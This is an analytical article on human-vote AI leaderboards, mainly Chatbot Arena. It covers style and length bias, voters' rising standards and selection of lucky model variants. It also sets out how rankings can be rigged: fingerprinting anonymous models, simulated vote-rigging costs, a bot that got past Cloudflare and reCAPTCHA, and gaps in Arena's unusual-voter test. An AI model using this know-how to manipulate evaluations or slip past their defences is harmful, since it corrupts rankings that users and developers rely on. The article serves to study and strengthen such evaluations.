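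Scale AI, one of Arena's competitors, runs a ranking based on comparisons inside its own chat application. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) states that an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The remaining 13% were presumably ties. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth place to tenth.

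Formatting affected Scale AI's ranking partly by accident. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often sent plain text without the markup that the application turns into headings and lists, and Scale AI left their answers unchanged. Controlling for formatting raised o3 from ninth to fifth, which suggests that voters had been marking it down for a setting that a developer could change with one line of instructions.

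Scale AI's users also preferred answers that took longer to load. The company guesses that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought. DSArena's voters likewise favoured models that had worked for longer, but Caoui, using Arena's votes, reached the opposite conclusion. He found that among models with similar test scores, people preferred those that don't reason before answering to those that do, which he attributed to the wait. The three analyses control for different things, and each explanation of what voters think about waiting is a guess.

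### Should style count?

Scale AI says it corrects for style so that its ranking reflects what models can do rather than "superficial aspects of presentation". LMSYS was less sure that style and ability can be cleanly separated. It wrote that the choice of what to correct for was "to some extent up to our interpretation", and that people care about how a response is presented as well as its content.

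Caoui goes further and counts style as part of the product. He estimated how much better off chatbot users became between July 2024 and July 2025 as models improved. Greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and most of the rest came from text that suited people better. Tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain in practical guidance. Numbered steps help someone bleeding a radiator, for example, and a ranking that removed all credit for them would be less useful to that person.

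Caoui measures benefit by votes, which weakens this argument. If a voter picks a wrong answer because it sounds confident, his method counts that confidence as a benefit. A fairer test would be whether people would still want the feature if they knew everything about the answer. They would usually still want clear formatting, but not misplaced confidence. They might or might not want a longer answer, since it may contain more help or just take longer to read.

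A feature's effect on votes also depends on the question. Caoui found that formatting helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. Voters liked complex language in answers about maths and programming but disliked it in most practical advice. A single coefficient for each feature averages over these differences, so it will understate how much lists help in a recipe and overstate how much they help in a love poem.

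### What a regression cannot separate

Style and quality often have the same cause, so better data analysis alone won't resolve the dispute. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate.

Suppose a model writes 600 tokens when it can solve a problem and 300 when it can't, and wins 70% of battles in the first case and 40% in the second. Suppose also that voters care only about the solution. A regression that includes length but not correctness will still show that long answers win far more often. Style control will then lower the model's rating because its correct answers are longer.

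Loading time creates the same difficulty. When Scale AI controlled for it, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that thinks before answering fell from second place to seventh. If thinking improves the answer but also delays it, controlling for the delay removes some of the credit for the improvement. Scale AI found that thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easy ones, which were more common. Controlling for loading time may therefore be roughly right for Scale AI's typical user but wrong for someone with a hard problem.

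Features left out of the regression cause the opposite error. The four features in LMSYS's regression don't include tone, confidence, tables or citations. Votes that a model wins through these still count towards its strength, except where they correlate with length or formatting. Chen and colleagues said they would soon add tone to the controls in every category of the leaderboard, but the text ranking's published history has only two versions, one with style control and one without.

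Arena could measure the effect of style better with an experiment. It could take an answer, have someone shorten it or strip out its formatting without changing the content, and show each version to a random half of voters. Any difference in votes would come from the style. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomised trials. They would show how many votes a heading or an extra paragraph adds, though people could still disagree about whether those votes should count.

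Until then, comparing Arena's text rankings with and without style control is useful. A model that does well in both probably doesn't owe its place to length, headings, lists or bold text. If it does well only without style control, it might be padding its answers or explaining them more fully, and the scores can't show which.

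## How voters' standards rise over time

A voter who picks one of the two answers is comparing them with each other, but a voter who clicks "both are bad" is comparing them with their own idea of a good answer. If people come to expect more, they will reject answers they used to accept, even though the answers are no worse.

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, and sometimes they are right. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed in 2024 that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than it had in March. But rising expectations would produce the same complaints about a chatbot that had not changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu separated the two explanations by studying Arena's votes on models that did not change.

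### The same pairs, month after month

The researchers started with the log of votes that LMSYS released in August 2024 and kept only battles between fixed models. The fixed models were 33 dated versions that developers offered as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) were public. Excluding 23 names that could point to a changing model left 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of models.

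The mix of models on Arena changed over those months, so comparing all the votes from one year with all those from the next would have been misleading. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared each pair only with itself:

P("both are bad") = α + β × (months since May 2023)

Each pair has its own α, which reflects how often voters reject that pair's answers in general. The monthly change, β, is an average over all pairs. If more weak models join Arena, their pairs get higher αs, but β stays the same.

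The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month (95% interval 1.4 to 2.1), and "both are bad" averaged 17.1% of votes. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. About 92% of the votes date from 2024, and a typical vote concerned a pair of chatbots whose matchups spanned only about two months. Among the few pairs whose matchups spanned at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. Separate estimates for each month put August 2024 17.8 points above May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. Even that estimate may be too high, because rejections jumped during a surge of traffic in the last week of the log.

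The models on Arena improved by an average of 245 rating points. A typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% at the start of the period to 20.6% at the end.

### More rejections, same preferences

The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ordinary ties hardly changed. In pairs at least 20 rating points apart, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner. This share had no trend in 2024 (0.00 percentage points a month). Over the 7.4 months, rejections rose by about 14 percentage points, while the 95% interval for the total change in the stronger model's share was ±1.9 percentage points.

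This is evidence against voters becoming more careless, since random votes would have pulled the stronger model's share towards one half. It also fits an old finding in psychology that people judge two things side by side more consistently than they rate one thing alone.

Preferences were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, then settled 4 to 6 points below it from December. Those early months had few votes and few models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general. But the evidence for stable preferences comes only from 2024, and pairs that moved in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

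### Harder questions, altered models and a new page

Chen, Zheng and Zhu ran the comparison 28 ways to test other explanations. The rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month and was statistically significant in all but one of them. The table shows some of these estimates, followed by the results for returning voters and newcomers.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
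| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for prompt language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts, one turn only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Models with steady answer length | 1.16 |
| Between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
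| First votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Part of the rise may have come from people asking harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. An AI model had labelled every prompt for difficulty by the same criteria, and adjusting for those labels barely reduced the rise. But the log doesn't contain the prompts, and all the recorded features of the prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. For unrecorded features to account for the whole trend, a complete description of the prompts would have to explain 23% of the variation, assuming that unrecorded features distort the trend to the same degree as recorded ones.

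A better test would compare votes on identical prompts in both years. The closest available group is prompts flagged in the log as frequently repeated. The estimate for these prompts is 1.61 points a month, but the margin of error, about ±1.9, is too wide to settle the question.

A developer can also change how a fixed model runs, for example by giving it new hidden instructions or a tighter limit on answer length. Such changes often affect how much the model writes, which the log records. Only eight of the 40 models checked had a steady answer length, and rejections of pairs drawn from those eight rose about a third more slowly than average. Part of the overall rise could therefore come from changes in how models ran, although these pairs also differ from the full set in the models and months they cover.

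Redesigns of the page seem a less likely cause. Programmers changed the voting page's code 56 times during the period, 11 times substantially. Rejections rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points at the substantial changes, and by the same amount on 36 dates that the researchers chose for comparison.

### Regulars and newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because later buyers are harder to please than early enthusiasts. The mix of Arena's voters could have changed in the same way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, and found that they became harsher by an average of 1.90 points a month. For those that had judged the same pair more than a month apart, the estimate was 2.30 points, though it is based on only 11,642 votes.

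Later newcomers were also harsher. A person who first voted in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than one who first voted in May 2023. Later newcomers may have used better chatbots before they reached Arena, or they may have been a different kind of person. The results for returning voters matter more because we can't tell from first votes which explanation is right.

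The identifiers come from network addresses, so two students who vote months apart at one university may look like a single voter whose standards have changed. Dropping the busiest 1% of identifiers, which probably include many shared addresses, lowered the estimate only to 1.83. Shared addresses are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, but home and mobile addresses can also pass from one person to another.

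Practice on Arena may explain part of the change. Within the same month, voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to reject a pair than those with fewer. Adjusting for the number of earlier votes lowered the rise among returning voters from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month.

### Why people might become harder to please

The psychologist Harry Helson proposed in his adaptation-level theory that people judge things against a reference level formed by their past experience. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of a patient who rated chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then rated the same pain at 5 after the worse pain of a kidney stone. Health researchers call this recalibration, which *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* defines as a change in a person's internal standard of measurement. Similarly, someone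 who has used a better chatbot may lower their opinion of an older one.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe the decision with a simple rule. A voter who perceives the quality of the two answers as *q*A and *q*B, and accepts nothing below a threshold *r*, rejects both when

max(*q*A, *q*B) < *r*

Rejections can increase because *r* rises or because the voter looks more closely and notices more flaws, which lowers *q*. The vote is the same in both cases, but a person who has learned that chatbots invent references, and now checks them, has become a better judge without necessarily expecting more.

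Arena pairs models at random, which allows a partial test of whether exposure to better models makes people harsher. Voters who happened to see a stronger model in one battle were no more likely to reject the pair in the next. The researchers had predicted this, since one battle should hardly move a reference level built up over months. The result is therefore compatible with Helson's theory but does not support it. The monthly trend cannot identify the cause either, because the average strength of Arena's models rose almost linearly with time, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months.

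People may also have broadened what they call "bad". David Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that when examples of a category become rare, people begin to include borderline cases. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that rarity can also have the opposite effect, depending partly on whether people learn if their answers were right. Arena's voters get no such feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers who judged images of skin lesions without feedback widened the rare category only slightly, and the change could have been due to chance. If Arena's voters behave similarly, this effect would explain little of the rise.

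Ratings on online marketplaces have moved the other way. Filippas, Horton and Golden found in *Reputation Inflation* (2022) that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose in five marketplaces. In the one they could examine closely, much of the increase came from buyers who gave higher ratings without being more satisfied. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari tested new rating questions on an online labour market. Average ratings did not rise over 90 days, but those from frequent raters may have risen by a full point after 100 ratings. Arena's frequent voters, by contrast, were harsher than its occasional ones. This may be because a low rating can lose a freelancer work, whereas an Arena voter can reject two unnamed chatbots without upsetting anyone.

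### Unchanged models as a reference

If voters become harsher towards all models at once, a site can measure the change on some models and subtract it from others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on 18 unchanged models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Rejections rose significantly for 17 of them, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. The average rise fell to 0.19 points a month when the researchers subtracted from each model's results the monthly changes they had estimated from pairs that didn't include it.

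Suppose the rejection rate for one model's pairs rises from 15% to 22%, while the rate for other unchanged pairs rises by 6 percentage points. Subtracting those 6 points from the model's 7-point increase leaves 1 point that might be due to the model.

The correction does not depend on why the other pairs' rejections rose. It removes the effect of anything that affects all models equally, including harder questions or a new page design, so its success is not evidence that higher standards caused the rise. It does not remove the effect of changes that affect only some models. After the correction, three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

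The method needs old models to stay in use. Arena may retire a model when it is no longer publicly accessible or when a newer one appears in the same series, under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Saved answers to a fixed set of questions would last longer and also keep the questions constant.

### Effects on rankings and stored labels

Judging by the 2024 votes, this drift would have little effect on a ranking based only on which answer people prefer. It affects Arena's scores slightly more if "both are bad" still counts as half a win for each model, as it did in the early code. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model.

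In a pair of models that matches the 2024 averages, 63.5% of votes pick a winner, and the stronger model gets 66.5% of those. If every other vote counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model scores 60.5% and leads by 74 rating points. After six months of drift, about ten in every hundred votes have changed from picking a winner to "both are bad". The stronger model then scores 58.8% and leads by 62 points, although nobody's preferences have changed.

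This shrinkage leaves models in the same order if people judge them in the same months. But if two equally good models each faced the same weaker opponent, one in January and the other in July, the January model would finish 12 points ahead. The overall effect on the list is probably small, since Chen, Zheng and Zhu found a correlation of 0.999 between scores that count both kinds of tie and scores that omit them. Still, when ratings span hundreds of points, a correlation that high allows shifts of a few points, which could reorder closely ranked models.

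Omitting the votes without a winner would remove the problem. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Raphael Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws made predictions of battles 1% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, though they did not separate "both are bad" from ordinary ties. However, omitting these votes also makes models look easier to tell apart than they are, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) points out. In the forum thread *Human level representation?*, a user proposed counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence over both models. That would have made the drift much worse, and humans would have appeared to improve every month.

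Rising standards are a bigger problem for stored judgments of whether an answer is acceptable, because the meaning of those judgments depends on when they were made. A company that combines labels from 2023 and 2024 mixes two standards, and a company that tracks complaints about an unchanged model may conclude that the model has got worse. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a research copy of Arena votes, stores "both are bad" as 0, the same value as a loss. Anyone who averages those values over time could think that models are getting worse when voters are actually getting stricter.

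People can also change their minds about a single answer after they act on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), users sometimes revised their first judgments of a chatbot's answers when they reflected on them later. Comparing models with unchanged ones can't correct for this, because it adjusts only for the month of the vote, not for what the voter learned afterward.

Whether to correct for voters' rising standards depends on what the labels are for. A developer checking whether an update damaged a model needs a fixed standard, but a developer measuring whether customers are satisfied today should use today's standard, even if the same answers would have pleased those customers a year earlier.

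## Votes cast to move a ranking

Some voters may try to change a model's rank. Their votes distort the ranking far more than random votes do, because they all favour the same model and so don't cancel out.

### Who gains from a false vote

Developers have the most obvious motive, because a high rank can bring in revenue, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking*. Fans of a company or a country have less to gain, but casting a few votes takes almost no effort, and they may not consider it cheating. Nobody appears to have measured how many of Arena's voters back a favourite.

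Some people also bet on the ranking. According to the betting-information site DeFi Rate, the betting exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket will both use Arena's text ranking without style control, as it stands on 31 December, to settle their December 2026 markets on the best AI model.

Earlier markets also used the ranking. One that ended on 31 January 2026 depended on the highest Arena score, according to the rules given in Struct's *will mistral have the best ai model at the end of january*. The contract on Mistral alone, a long shot, had a trading volume of $266,000. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) reported that in August 2025 trading in AI markets totaled about $20 million and one bettor made $10,000 in a few hours.

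A bet on first place depends only on the ranking at the deadline, and it pays the same whether the winner leads by one point or fifty. A dishonest bettor therefore needs to shift the ranking only slightly and briefly, while a developer wants a lasting lead. The possible profit is much smaller than the trading volume, because the same contract can be traded many times.

### Recognising a model

Arena hides the models' names, so a dishonest voter has to work out which model wrote which answer. This is often possible because models have habits, such as favourite words and a typical length of answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested 22 models and could recognise most of them with more than 95% accuracy. (This is not the group that changed first place by removing two votes.)

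That accuracy comes from tests in which half of the answers were from the target model. Arena's data then covered 129 models, so any one of them would appear in only about 1.6% of battles. An attacker who was wrong 5% of the time would have at least three false alarms for every correct identification. Votes on false alarms would mostly help or hurt other models at random, so they would waste effort without ruining the attack.

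Programs can also identify which model wrote an answer on the real site. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, collected 360 answers from three models through Arena, and their program picked the right model out of 25 for 328 of them. The title of *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) suggests that image rankings may have the same weakness.

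### What the simulations found

Researchers have tested false votes on copies of Arena's past data to avoid corrupting the real ranking. Zhao and colleagues used the same 57,477 votes and three models as in their simulation of careless voting. When attackers controlled 10% of the votes, the models rose from 21st to 17th, from 36th to 29th and from 39th to 28th. This took no more than about 190 false votes per model. Zhao and colleagues say every model rose more than four places, but the first rose exactly four.

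In a simulation that used 1.67 million votes, Huang, Nasr and colleagues had attackers vote only when they thought they had recognised the target. The attackers therefore had to start many more battles than they voted in.

| Change in rank | False votes | Battles started | Cost at $2.20 a battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | $40,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | $99,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | $453,000 |
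| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | $53,000 |

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that an attack on Arena with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for sample answers used to learn how each model tends to respond. They estimated that if Arena stopped counting votes on repeated questions, an attacker would have to pay about $2.20 to prepare for each new question. They give no total for an attack under this rule, so the last column multiplies $2.20 by the number of battles. It leaves out the cost of extra accounts.

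The rule may raise the cost much less than that. Min and colleagues collected 360 answers, half of them to questions their program had not seen in training, and it still identified 161 of those 180. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also note that developers can recognise their own models far more easily than outsiders can. The defence would therefore do least to stop developers, who have the strongest commercial motive.

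Min and colleagues exploited the fact that a vote can affect the scores of models that weren't in the battle. If model A has often beaten model C, false votes for C make those old wins count for more and raise A's score. They write in their abstract that adding hundreds of rigged votes to 1.7 million existing ones can improve a model's rank. But their main experiments added 20,000 votes, which raised the target models by about ten places on average. Voting only for the target models raised them by about four.

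In those experiments, the attackers knew every model's identity. When half of the battles stayed anonymous, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six. The target models also started at about 92nd place on average, so a rise of ten places from there is weak evidence of how easily someone could change the leader.

Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 votes to a set of about 100,000, which raised some of the 55 ranked models by as many as 20 places. They also found that voters can help a model without casting false votes, by asking only the kind of question it answers well. Adding battles in Hungarian, for example, moved the model Reka Core from 33rd to 18th.

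The Hungarian result probably exaggerates the effect. For each model, Fleisig and colleagues picked the language in which it ranked highest, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. With so few battles, a model's best result out of about 40 languages will often be due to luck, and the simulation then repeated those results thousands of times. But models still rose by up to 14 places when the team grouped questions by broader traits, such as creativity and maths.

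A few thousand Hungarians who enjoyed comparing chatbots would have the same effect on the ranking as an organised campaign in Hungarian. No test of honesty could prevent this effect, because every vote may be sincere.

Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of votes needed to move a model up grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes in the ranking. In their data, some models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes. The same proportion of Arena's 9.2 million text votes would be about 185,000. Moving a model in Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and web search, would take far fewer.

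### What happened on the live site

Only one of these teams, Zhao and colleagues, reports having voted on Arena itself. On 13 October 2024, they used a program to enter 100 questions and submit a vote on each. The program got past Cloudflare's bot detection and Google's reCAPTCHA, which are meant to block automated visitors. The team made every vote a tie to avoid distorting the data. They did not report whether Arena later discarded the votes, so the test doesn't show that votes submitted this way counted toward the ranking.

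A fifth of the answers came from two Yi-Lightning models, whose developer released them two days later. Zhao and colleagues assume that Arena was showing the new models more often to collect votes on them quickly. At that rate, attackers would have needed far fewer battles to find them.

Nobody appears to have documented a successful attempt to manipulate Arena's ranking. Arena said in a January 2025 paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempts. A forum user has claimed to have bypassed the site's protections, which Arena disputed, but nobody has confirmed either account. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because a well-made false vote looks like a real one.

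### How many false votes a result can survive

Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the leader in Arena's early text data by adding nine votes, and ran the same test on six other sets of comparisons. They counted how many results they had to reverse or add to put a different competitor first, and stopped if the changes reached 5% of the data.

| Comparisons | Total | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
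| Arena, text | 57,477 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, text, AI judge | 49,938 | 6 | 21 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 15 | 55 |
| Arena, images | 29,849 | 25 | More than 5% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 12 | More than 5% |
| MT-bench, experts | 3,355 | 46 | More than 5% |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 3 | 9 |

Adding votes is closer to what an outsider could do than reversing them, which requires access to other people's votes. Arena's image and web-development rankings were much harder to change this way than its text ranking, although they had fewer votes.

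The figure of nine for the text ranking is based on an attacker who can choose which models to compare, but Arena chooses them. If Arena drew evenly from the 2,016 possible pairs, an attacker would need about 18,000 battles to cast nine votes on a particular pair.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, propose that sites publish how many forged votes each claim in a ranking can survive. Suppose model A has won 6,000 of 10,000 battles against model B. If 2,000 of A's wins were forged, the genuine votes would be tied, so the claim that A is better can survive slightly fewer than 2,000 forgeries. The published number would be lower still, to allow for chance. If A had won only 5,100 battles, the share implied by a 7-point lead, its margin of 200 would be barely more than chance could produce, and the claim would survive few forgeries or none.

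In Khosravi and Huo's analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes, the order of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when they checked all pairs at once, they could not certify that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their simulated attacks, a few hundred false votes were enough to make ordinary confidence intervals support the wrong order.

### Arena's test for unusual voters

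The test that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024 looks for people who vote differently from earlier voters. It gives each vote a p-value, which is low if few earlier voters on the same pair of models made that choice. A vote counts as 1 if it favours the model listed second and 0 if it favours the model listed first. Then

p = (1 + number of past votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + number of past votes)

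The test combines a person's p-values into one number, using a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

Here *j* is the number of votes so far. Low p-values make M large, and the test flags the voter if M passes a threshold that rises with each vote. It checks at five random points in the first 100 votes, so nobody can plan around the checks.

Suppose 99 people have voted on a pair and only nine chose the second model. Another vote for that model gets a p-value of (1 + 9)/100, or 0.10, and adds 4.6 to M. A vote for the first model gets a p-value of 1 and adds nothing. The figures in the table are for the stricter of the two settings that Chiang and colleagues tried, and for a person whose votes are all on pairs like this one.

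| Votes so far | M | Threshold | Flagged if checked now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for the unpopular model | 13.8 | 15.0 | No |
| 4 for the unpopular model | 18.4 | 18.2 | Yes |
| 4 for the unpopular model, 1 for the popular one | 18.4 | 21.2 | No |

One ordinary vote is enough to keep the test from detecting four strange ones. The formula, as Chiang and colleagues printed it, also detects strange votes in only one direction. If the unpopular model had been listed first, every vote for it would have had a p-value of 1, and the test would never have flagged the voter.

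The test is weakest when two models are almost equal, which is when false votes matter most. If half of earlier voters chose the second model, each further vote for it gets a p-value of about 0.5. Someone who voted for it 100 times in a row would have a test statistic, M, of about 139, far below the threshold of about 243. The test also can't catch a group of people who each cast only a few votes.

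Sincere voters can also look suspicious. Suppose the unpopular model writes much better Polish than its rival, but most earlier voters on the pair wrote in English. A Polish speaker who preferred it four times in a row would have the same M as the flagged voter in the table. The test compares votes on the same models but doesn't account for the question or its language, so it is most likely to remove people whose needs differ from the majority's.

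The test could easily flag more innocent people than cheats. In the small trial by Chiang and colleagues, the stricter setting caught about half of the suspicious users and wrongly flagged one of the 25 ordinary users. If those rates held on a site where 1% of users were suspicious, the test would flag about 45 of every thousand users, and 40 of them would be ordinary. Because the trial had so few ordinary users, the true rate of false alarms could be much higher or lower.

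Min and colleagues tried a blunter filter, which discards new votes for a model that is a clear underdog by current scores. Even under a strict version, their best attacks still raised a model six or seven places. The filter would also distort a ranking based on honest votes. If a model should win 25% of its battles against a stronger one, the strict version would discard all of those wins and leave the stronger model with a perfect record against it.

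### What stronger defences cost

In late 2024, Zhao and colleagues listed Arena's defences: the bot detection that their program got past, the test for unusual voters, a limit on daily votes from each internet address, and the removal of the most heavily repeated questions. Huang, Nasr and colleagues, whose team included several people from Arena, wrote in January 2025 that the site was adding a login. Arena still discards duplicates and votes from unusual users. It is unclear whether every voter must now sign in, and Arena has good reason to keep the details of its defences private.

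Each defence deters some honest voters, though nobody appears to have published how many. Requiring people to sign in makes false accounts more expensive, and it would let Arena count each person once instead of relying on internet addresses. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous. Someone with an embarrassing medical question might not ask it, and someone who came for one quick answer might leave. If a sign-in page turned away 30% of voters at random, confidence intervals would widen by about a fifth, but the larger risk is that those who left would differ from those who stayed.

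Limits on voting mostly affect enthusiasts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest that a site could set the limit at the median number of questions per user, which would restrict about half of its honest users. A higher limit might make Arena's ranking more representative by reducing the influence of its busiest voters. But a limit for each internet address would also restrict people who share one. Bot checks take honest visitors little time, but they can't stop an attacker who hires real people to vote.

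Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving equal weight to groups of similar questions, so that voters would gain nothing by flooding the site with questions in Hungarian. Taken literally, this would give Hungarian as much influence as English, and somebody would have to decide which questions belong together.

They also suggest preventing people from viewing many comparisons without voting. This would hinder attackers who wait for one model to appear. But visitors who had to vote before asking another question would have a new reason to click without reading.

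## How developers choose the version that voters like

Biased votes can change the chatbots as well as their ranking. Before a release, a developer usually has several candidate versions of a model, each trained a little differently. Arena lets developers enter these privately under code names and tells them how each one did. The developer can then release the version that voters liked best. If voters prefer flattering answers, the developer may release the most flattering version to everyone, including people who have never heard of Arena.

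When developers test several variants, the winner scores highest partly by luck and partly because voters prefer it. Scoring it again with new votes removes the effect of luck, but its score will still be higher because voters prefer it.

### The lucky variant

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. A standard error is the typical size of a chance error, about half the plus-or-minus figure that Arena publishes. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard errors too high, so the winner looks about 15 points better than it is.

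The standard error of a score in close contests is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. The table uses this to estimate how many points the highest-scoring of several equally good variants will gain by luck.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

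Counting only votes cast after the release would remove this luck from the ranking. If the test votes are kept, new votes dilute it. A variant that was 15 points too high after 1,200 votes will be, on average, 7.5 points too high after another 1,200 and 1.5 after 12,000 in total.

Luck also helps developers who openly enter several copies of a model. Hays, Li and colleagues simulated this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026. Some models rose seven places or more when their developer added a single copy and counted only the higher-ranked of the two.

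Rankings based on fixed tests have the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high because models at the top of any ranking tend to have been lucky. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

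But similar variants get less of this luck on a fixed test, because they tend to get the same questions right. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants may offer only as many chances at a lucky score as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. On Arena, each variant faces different voters with different questions, so even identical copies can get different scores.

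### The variant that voters really prefer

Now suppose that voters do like some of the ten variants more than others, and the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With the same standard error of 10, the winner will on average score 34 points above the typical variant. About 7 of those points are luck, and the other 27 will remain however many new votes are collected, provided that voters' tastes stay the same.

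The 27-point gain may not come entirely from better answers. If usefulness and charm each account for half of the variation in scores between variants, each contributes about half of the gain. A variant that earns 10 more points than another for usefulness but 30 fewer for charm will score 20 points lower, and the developer will drop it.

The Decoder reported that Arena has called optimising models for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". That is a fair defence when voters want what other users want and can tell whether they are getting it. It doesn't apply when a voter fails to notice a confidently stated mistake.

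Competition for the same votes could also make chatbots more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites work by Donahue and Raghavan showing that scoring by ordinary win rate can encourage developers to make similar products. The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini families had converged in how much they compliment users but still differed in their use of bold and italics. This comparison can't show whether Arena contributed to the convergence.

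### Who tested in private

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much private testing was going on by counting the unreleased models in about 5,800 battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025. Meta had 27, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for questions about images.

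Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. They learned about multiple private tests only when they asked Arena about this in November 2024.

Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which comes close to admitting that the published rules had left this out.

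Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they make more models. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's nine presumably include the four that Singh and colleagues entered as an experiment.

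The counts of who used private testing don't prove deliberate favouritism, because they don't show whether Arena turned anyone away. However, even if private testing was open to every company, advertising it poorly would still help the companies that knew about it.

### Two identical models

Singh and colleagues entered two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

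Arena objected that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so their scores weren't meaningfully different. This is correct, since chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time with intervals that wide. But it doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' argument that a developer can get two scores for one model and publish the higher one. The experiment shows how that would happen.

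The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is harder to explain by chance, which would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Voters probably did prefer one version, but one pair of models isn't enough to show how much candidates usually differ.

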